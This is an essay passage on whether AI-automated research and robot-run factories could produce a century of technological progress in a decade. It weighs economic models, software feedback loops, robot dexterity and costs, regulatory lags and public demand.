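"Machines" here include microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI takes over no human tasks and improves machines at only half of the tasks they already do, research speeds up by at most 44 percent. For a tenfold speed-up, machines must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however capable they are. The more tasks they take over beyond that, the less productive they need to be. They must be about 100 times as productive as today's machines if they take over 60 percent of human tasks, and about 10 times as productive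 if they take over 80 percent.

Combining the two approaches leaves much less margin. Suppose thinking makes up 70 percent of research costs, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, and AI makes all of it free and infinitely good. If laboratories spend the savings on experiments, research in Jones's model speeds up by at most 1/0.3², or 11-fold. That is just fast enough at first for a century of progress in a decade, but progress slows as ideas get harder to find. With an 11-fold boost and ordinary research effort still growing by 4 percent a year, the idea production function gives about 53 years of progress in ten years. The real limit could be lower, because part of what laboratories spend on labour pays for handling samples and building equipment.

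MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People could move from desk work to laboratory work, and robots could eventually join them. These changes would weaken the limit in Jones's model by replacing physical tasks with thinking or by supplying more physical inputs. The effect would vary by field. A good simulation can replace many tests of a new aircraft wing, but nobody can yet simulate a patient well enough to skip a clinical trial.

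They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine. The argument holds if "a century of progress" means total discoveries across all fields. It is weaker for total factor productivity, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because fields that become very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming and manufacturing did.

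### Can millions of AI researchers work at once?

At λ = 0.75, 100 times as much research effort makes progress about 32 times as fast. Under the same rule, ten million times as much effort would make progress almost 180,000 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But the evidence for the rule comes from 1930 to 2020, when the effective number of researchers grew only about 20-fold.

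MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also try a version in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. In this version, ten million times as much effort raises the growth of technology from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. That is still more than a tenfold increase, but the calculation ignores the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They acknowledge that the case is no longer clear once they include that effect. With β at 2.4, a starting rate of 1.25 percent and effort growing fivefold a year, the decade would bring a little under 40 years of progress.

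They credit this objection to the economist Phil Trammell, who has since developed it into a fuller theory. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team. They would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

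Trammell calls whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time "parallelization technology". An accurate simulation of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates large teams of AI agents. Research is limited either by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. In the past, the shortage was usually of researchers. If AI makes researchers abundant, there are three possibilities:

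- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual models still apply.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit in the model, but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep accelerating.

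A new copy of an AI model starts with the same knowledge as the others, and copies can share code and results without the years of training that human researchers need. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of a model tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him.

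Cunningham and Shetty explain the same limit with an apple tree. Suppose a tree has 100 apples and a robot can reach the lowest 40. It may pick those faster and more cheaply than a person, but a second robot of the same height can't get any more. Each new generation of models is like a taller robot, so AI produces a burst of progress after each release, until the ideas within its reach run out. In practice, companies release models so often that progress would look fairly smooth.

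The number of AI researchers is a poor measure of research effort unless their ability also rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an extreme example. In a standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That is hard to believe, because a researcher who identifies the right experiment can save many others from running the wrong ones. The importance of ability also means that the 25-fold estimate could be too low, since MacAskill and Moorhouse counted only more copies of AI researchers and left out smarter ones.

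This objection is harder to answer than the one about experiments because there is so little evidence. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model efficiently, for the same length of time. If 10,000 agents hardly do better than 1,000, they are mostly duplicating work. Companies could run this experiment now, and it would provide better evidence on whether AI could produce a century of progress in a decade than another forecast of computing power.

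### Do harder ideas cancel the gain?

Ideas have become much harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. With the parameter values MacAskill and Moorhouse use, keeping up that pace takes about nine times as many researchers each time technology doubles.

Their equation already includes this effect, so it can't be counted again as a separate objection. The effect is why research effort has to grow by 40 percent a year after the initial jump, but in the conservative forecast it grows ten times as fast, at 400 percent a year. The estimate of β also has to be extrapolated less far than the estimate of λ, because a century of progress would raise technology about 3.5-fold, while research effort would rise far beyond anything in the historical record.

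The growing difficulty of finding new ideas does matter for what follows the decade. Once AI research effort stops growing, progress slows because each advance makes the next one harder. A century of progress in a decade would then be a very large but temporary burst.

### Do fixed lags matter?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a fixed lag would delay the century of progress without cancelling it, and that shortening the lag would add a further, one-off gain. This reply works only for lags that come after the research, because a lag between discoveries lowers the rate of discovery itself. If each discovery depends on a five-year test of the previous one, only two such steps fit in a decade, however many AI researchers there are.

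### When does AI speed up its own improvement?

AI can improve the tools that produce AI, but this kind of feedback loop doesn't necessarily accelerate. The first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959, presumably saved time for the engineers who designed the next one. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier as an example of a feedback loop that stopped almost immediately.

Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software, which doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The larger team then works on the next doubling, which is harder. If that takes 9.6 months and every later doubling also takes 80 percent as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 60 months, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite after five years. If each doubling instead takes 25 percent longer than the last, efficiency rises about 12-fold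 in five years.

The first result is a singularity, though in reality something outside the model would stop it. Growth accelerates like this only if doubling the research input more than doubles the efficiency of the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that it usually does in several areas of software. Ideas get harder to find much faster in the economy as a whole, so many economists expect a software explosion to be easier to start than a general technology explosion.

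Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. MacAskill wrote it with Tom Davidson and another colleague, so it isn't independent support for the argument he makes with Moorhouse.

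Several things could interrupt the software loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points to shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the time it takes to develop each new system. If training and testing a model takes three months, researchers must wait that long before using it to build the next one, however many ideas they have. But companies learn from one another, so AI research as a whole could accelerate even if no single company's work would do so alone.

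METR's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, as one would expect if such a loop had begun. But larger investments, more chips and better human research could produce the same pattern. The evidence would be stronger if each generation of models improved the next by more than the previous generation did, without a matching increase in money, chips or human effort.

### Why do two models with a shared author disagree?

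Anton Korinek helped write two 2026 papers that reach very different conclusions about AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, finds that growth can reach a singularity within six years. Even in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030.

Davidson and colleagues model the economy as a network in which progress in one sector helps research in others. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In the simulation that produces a singularity within six years, AI does all software research and 5 percent of research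 in other sectors.

Korinek and colleagues give AI a much smaller part in research than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. In their model, research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI increases research input only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research input are both 32 percent higher by 2030. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires research effort to rise at least 600-fold.

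The other reason the effect is small by 2030 is that most of the gain comes later. In the extreme scenario, technology improves by 2.02 percent a year in 2030 instead of 1.67 percent. If research input stayed 32 percent higher indefinitely, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than without AI, but most of that gain would take decades to build up. By 2030 the stock is only 0.61 percent larger, compared with 0.20 percent in the substantial scenario and 0.07 percent in the modest one.

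| | Davidson and colleagues | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in research | does all software research and 5% of other research | makes the economy larger, which pays for more research |
| Feedback | progress in each sector helps research in others, and output pays for research | output pays for research, but new ideas don't improve AI |
| Period | singularity within six years | about three and a half years, to the start of 2030 |
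| Physical tasks | don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough | hold back research throughout |

The most important difference is that Korinek and colleagues' model has no feedback from ideas to AI. They choose how good AI becomes in each scenario before they run the model. If AI improves quickly because it does its own research, that improvement is already in their assumptions and appears in the results as automation of ordinary work, not as faster research. They say the model can't produce the kind of explosive growth Davidson and colleagues describe, and that its estimate of the effect on innovation is likely a lower bound.

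The result of well under 1 percent is therefore weak evidence against a century of progress in a decade, though it does show that giving researchers a somewhat larger budget for a few years changes very little. The simulated six-year singularity is equally weak evidence that such a decade is coming, because the simulation starts with software research fully automated, whereas Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August. Trammell's objection also applies to such models, which usually assume that ever more researchers can work usefully at once.

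## Could factories, regulators and users keep pace with faster invention?

If AI produced a century of discoveries in a decade, people would still have to build the new machines, approve the new drugs and find uses for both. Some researchers expect robots to do the building and predict an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical output doubles every few years or faster.

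### How factories could multiply

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human-level AI and dextrous robots could do every task, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. Robots would extract materials, make parts, assemble other robots and build more factories and power stations.

They give a simple example. Automated factories can produce copies of themselves in two years, and three quarters of their capacity goes to copying. The rest makes other goods. A hundred factories become 175 after two years and about 306 after four. The general rule is

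doubling time = copying time × ln 2 / ln(1 + share of capacity used for copying)

which here gives 2 × 0.693 / 0.560, or about 2.5 years. After ten years there would be 16 times as many factories.

Years for the number of factories to double:

| Copying time | 25% of capacity used for copying | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 years | 12.4 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

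The two-year copying time is the hard part of the example, because it has to cover the whole supply chain. No real factory can copy itself, since it buys steel, chips and machine tools from other companies. The starting point matters too. If automated factories began as 0.1 percent of industry, they would need ten doublings, or about 25 years, to match the size of industry today, unless ordinary factories helped to build them.

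In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast American industries could expand together if robots did all the work. To account for supply chains, the calculation uses input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. It also includes the equipment and buildings each industry uses. Output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to purposes other than expansion. With construction delays included, the economy would still double in well under two years.

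That is so much faster than today mainly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. Building many more factories now would be pointless, since nobody could staff them.

Starting from today's economy would be slower. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors bid against one another for machinery and builders, so physical goods become more expensive at first, and more people may work in factories while the boom lasts.

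The tables are good evidence of how fast an economy could grow if robots could do every industrial job, but they contain no evidence of when robots will be able to do so. Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and argues that it could also operate machinery. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so fairly simple machines can do skilled work when a competent operator controls them.

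### The robots of 2026

Most factory robots are programmable arms that repeat a set movement. Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, can in principle take over a wider range of human jobs, but companies have sold far fewer of them. The table combines figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

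| Measure | Number | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 5 million | +9% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | more than 600,000 | +11% |
| Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | more than 22,000 | nearly +300% |
| Of these, for manufacturing and warehouses | about 4,000 | share rose to 18% |

At 9 percent a year, the number of industrial robots doubles in eight years. China doubled its number much faster, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, according to China Daily (2025). That is close to the pace in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, but people built and installed those robots, and Chinese factories did not double their output in those three years.

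The humanoid figures are less certain. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 shipped from China alone in the same six months. More than 60 percent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, so their rapid growth is weak evidence that they are replacing factory workers.

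Dexterity remains a serious problem. Researchers test it with benchmarks, sets of standard tasks that they often run in simulation:

- *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a model that learns partly from videos of people. It completed 51 percent of attempts on one set of two-handed tasks and 31 percent on another benchmark, the best result on each.
- On *Evo-DexBench* (2026), the best model succeeded 24 percent of the time. Nearly all the models scored below 4 percent on the longest tasks.
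- On *X2Real* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 54 to 34 percent when the setting was unfamiliar. Success was often close to zero on tasks such as plugging in a charger.
- The robot in *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) did better, with 82 percent on picking things up and putting them down and 64 percent on handling objects and using tools.

The tasks differ too much for the percentages to form a trend, but fitting things together precisely is clearly harder than moving them. *RoboDojo* (2026) sets up a comparison that could help show how much of the failure comes from the AI and how much from the robot's body. It has people with more than 1,500 hours of practice steer the same robots through the same tasks.

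Factories need much higher success rates than these. A robot that gets each movement right 99 percent of the time completes ten in a row only 90 percent of the time, and a hundred in a row 37 percent of the time. *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米* (古月, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Caijing, reports that Xiaomi spent three months raising the success rate of a nut-fitting robot from 90.2 to 98 percent. At one part a minute, that robot would still fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift.

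BMW's logistics chief says the humanoid robots being tested at its South Carolina plant are slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong of MIT adds that simpler machines can do many of the same jobs for much less money. This is a bigger problem for companies that sell humanoids than for the industrial explosion, because Binder expects robots to take many other forms, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse.

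### When would a robot pay for itself?

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot could replace a worker paid $50,000 a year and work five times as many hours. It would do $250,000 worth of work a year, cost $25,000 to run and pay for itself in less than six months. Returns like that would attract enormous investment.

Figures from 古月 give a very different result. One manufacturer's robots reportedly produce 0.5 to 0.7 times as much per hour as a person. Hands with many joints and a sense of touch cost more than 100,000 yuan each and last from a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial use. If the robot works at 0.6 of human speed, its work is worth $150,000 a year. If each hand costs 120,000 yuan and lasts two months, keeping the robot supplied with two hands costs about $200,000 a year, and the robot loses $75,000.

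If the same hands lasted two years, they would cost only about $17,000 a year, and the robot would pay for itself in eleven months even at 60% of human speed. Durable hands might therefore matter more than faster ones. Many jobs also need only a simple gripper. Chinese suppliers are already lowering the price of robot hands, but Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that they have not yet shown that the hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

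Robots should also get cheaper as companies make more of them. The price of solar panels fell by about 20 percent each time total production doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, their price would roughly halve as the total number ever made rose from 100,000 to a million.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, thinks engineers could solve the remaining problems with touch and contact in one to three years. His forecast should be discounted somewhat because he sells robots. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers what happens if physical work stays hard to automate for much longer. In Bara's example, where a physical task takes ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Between those two points, workers still receive half of all income.

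The 80-year gap depends on computing power growing by only 22 percent a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for the computing power that runs AI models, the gap would shrink to less than 18 years. The factor of ten million is also a rough guess, so the example is more useful for explaining why physical work could lag than for predicting how long it would lag.

### Construction and copper

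Power stations and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting permits, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. Copying a single plant in two years is therefore plausible if its suppliers have equipment ready, but less so if every company orders the same transformers and machine tools at once. Even if robots worked through the night, construction would still have to wait for concrete to harden.

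Raw materials look like a smaller problem, at least at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising the world's energy use 100-fold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper. Known and suspected deposits hold about 6.6 billion tons, enough for roughly a 33-fold increase, or five doublings. After that, mining companies would have to use much poorer ore. MacAskill and Moorhouse say 15 percent of the copper in the continental crust would be enough, but by their own figures the share needed is only 0.015 percent.

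Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even a tenfold rise in its costs would add about 9 percent to total costs. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from one year to nearly two. Even if there is enough metal in the ground, companies might not be able to open mines quickly enough.

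### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be important. Like Schumpeter, they separate invention from innovation and diffusion. AI methods can improve very quickly, but people still have to learn new skills, change their routines and rewrite rules.

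Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of self-driving cars can't measure crash rates by releasing the cars on every street at once, so they have to expand gradually and learn from each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

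Firms' light use of AI so far fits this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that models would stop improving, so the improvement since 2025 doesn't refute their argument, though it does weaken one part of it. Some organisations hold back because AI makes too many mistakes, and they could adopt it sooner if it made fewer. But a manager who won't give up control of a department may hold back however good the model is.

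The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also focuses on adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), but asks which countries gain the most. He finds that a country gains more by spreading general-purpose technologies widely through its economy than by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. It had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them.

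Ding makes similar arguments about Britain's industrialisation and about computers. Japan led in important electronics industries, but the United States adopted computing more widely. Three historical cases aren't conclusive, since the leading countries had other advantages too, but they make it risky to assume that the country with the best AI laboratory will have the most productive economy. The comparison may be weaker for AI because a model can supply some of the expertise that a country once had to train engineers to provide.

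### Would competition force the pace?

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it. Binder thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers, whom a company can hire without rebuilding anything, than like cars or trains. AI could also help firms reorganise, as it might in the insurance office. The comparison is fair for a task that one employee could do alone, but less convincing where a company needs someone to hold responsible, since it can't discipline or sue a model.

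Competition would add pressure. If one American state banned the robots, investors could build next door. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have far more industry. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much, including weapons. China already installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

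But competition alone does not make change quick. American manufacturers competed fiercely in 1900 and still took decades to replace old plants that were cheap to keep running. Binder's growth rates imply that AI-run factories would have a large enough cost advantage for owners to abandon working plants, but the robots now on trial at BMW don't offer an advantage that large.

Binder also argues that a few tasks that only people can do would not stop the growth. If people had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. As with other weak links, this assumes that nearly everyone can learn the remaining task and is willing to do it.

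### Laws, courts and elections

Some parts of society would hardly speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the past century with all its new technology but people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and riskier.

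A small example comes from the COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA's advisers met to discuss the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may be that the FDA has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. That rule could explain at most about half of the wait, and the FDA also had data to review.

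A short delay can become important when the rest of the process speeds up. Fifteen days is about 0.3 percent of the 14 years that other vaccines typically took to develop, but almost 5 percent of the 11 months that the COVID-19 vaccines took.

Lawmakers could shorten the notice period, but it gives outside experts and the public time to read the evidence and prepare objections. If AI helped them do this in three days, a shorter period might work just as well. Courts are harder to speed up. More judges would shorten the queue, but witnesses would still have to testify and juries would still have to deliberate.

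Elections follow fixed dates, so if technology advanced ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would cover as much change as the 40 years from 1986 to 2026. A technology could be invented and spread everywhere between one election and the next, before voters had a chance to judge how the president handled it. An AI adviser could explain the choices to officials and voters, but people who disagree would still need time to argue and reach a compromise.

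### Choosing to go slower

People may also decide they don't want change to come so quickly. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. The poll didn't measure what people would give up for a slower pace, but agreement across parties makes new restrictions more likely.

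Data centres give opponents something local to object to. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses and on electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Local votes can still matter a lot, because a company needs land, power and usually permission from local officials before it can build.

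Binder doubts that such resistance could last, since some country would always be tempted to allow the robots and become much richer. This is a reasonable argument that an industrial explosion could eventually happen somewhere, but it is weaker for the next ten years, when a few large countries will still control much of the supply of advanced chips and machinery. A delay of a few years could also give workers time to retrain and governments time to decide how to share the gains.

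### What people want from it

Even a society that welcomed AI would need uses for the extra production. In December 2026, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argued in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* that most economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, but few consider what the extra output would be for. Coyle argues that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, and that growth comes from problems they still want to solve.

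Lighting is the best example of how a product's share of the economy can shrink as it gets cheaper. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. People use far more light than they did, but they don't want 20,000 times as much, and generating electricity for all purposes now makes up only about 2 percent of British GDP. If AI makes much cognitive work almost free, that work's share of the economy could shrink too. Coyle expects spending to move towards trust, personal relationships and handmade goods.

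Binder's forecast avoids part of this objection because it measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. The number of factories could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly. Demand for physical goods is also far from satisfied. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double three times before reaching that level.

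However, people who want a house may not be able to pay for one. If robots replaced most workers and a few people owned the robots, poor families might have little to spend, and factories could end up mostly making more factories, or weapons for governments. How much most people gained from faster production would then depend on who received the income.

New inventions may also fail to match what people need. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of research topics shrank by nearly 5 percent. AI works best where data are already plentiful, so it may draw researchers away from neglected problems. A rare disease with few recorded patients could get less attention even as total discoveries rise.
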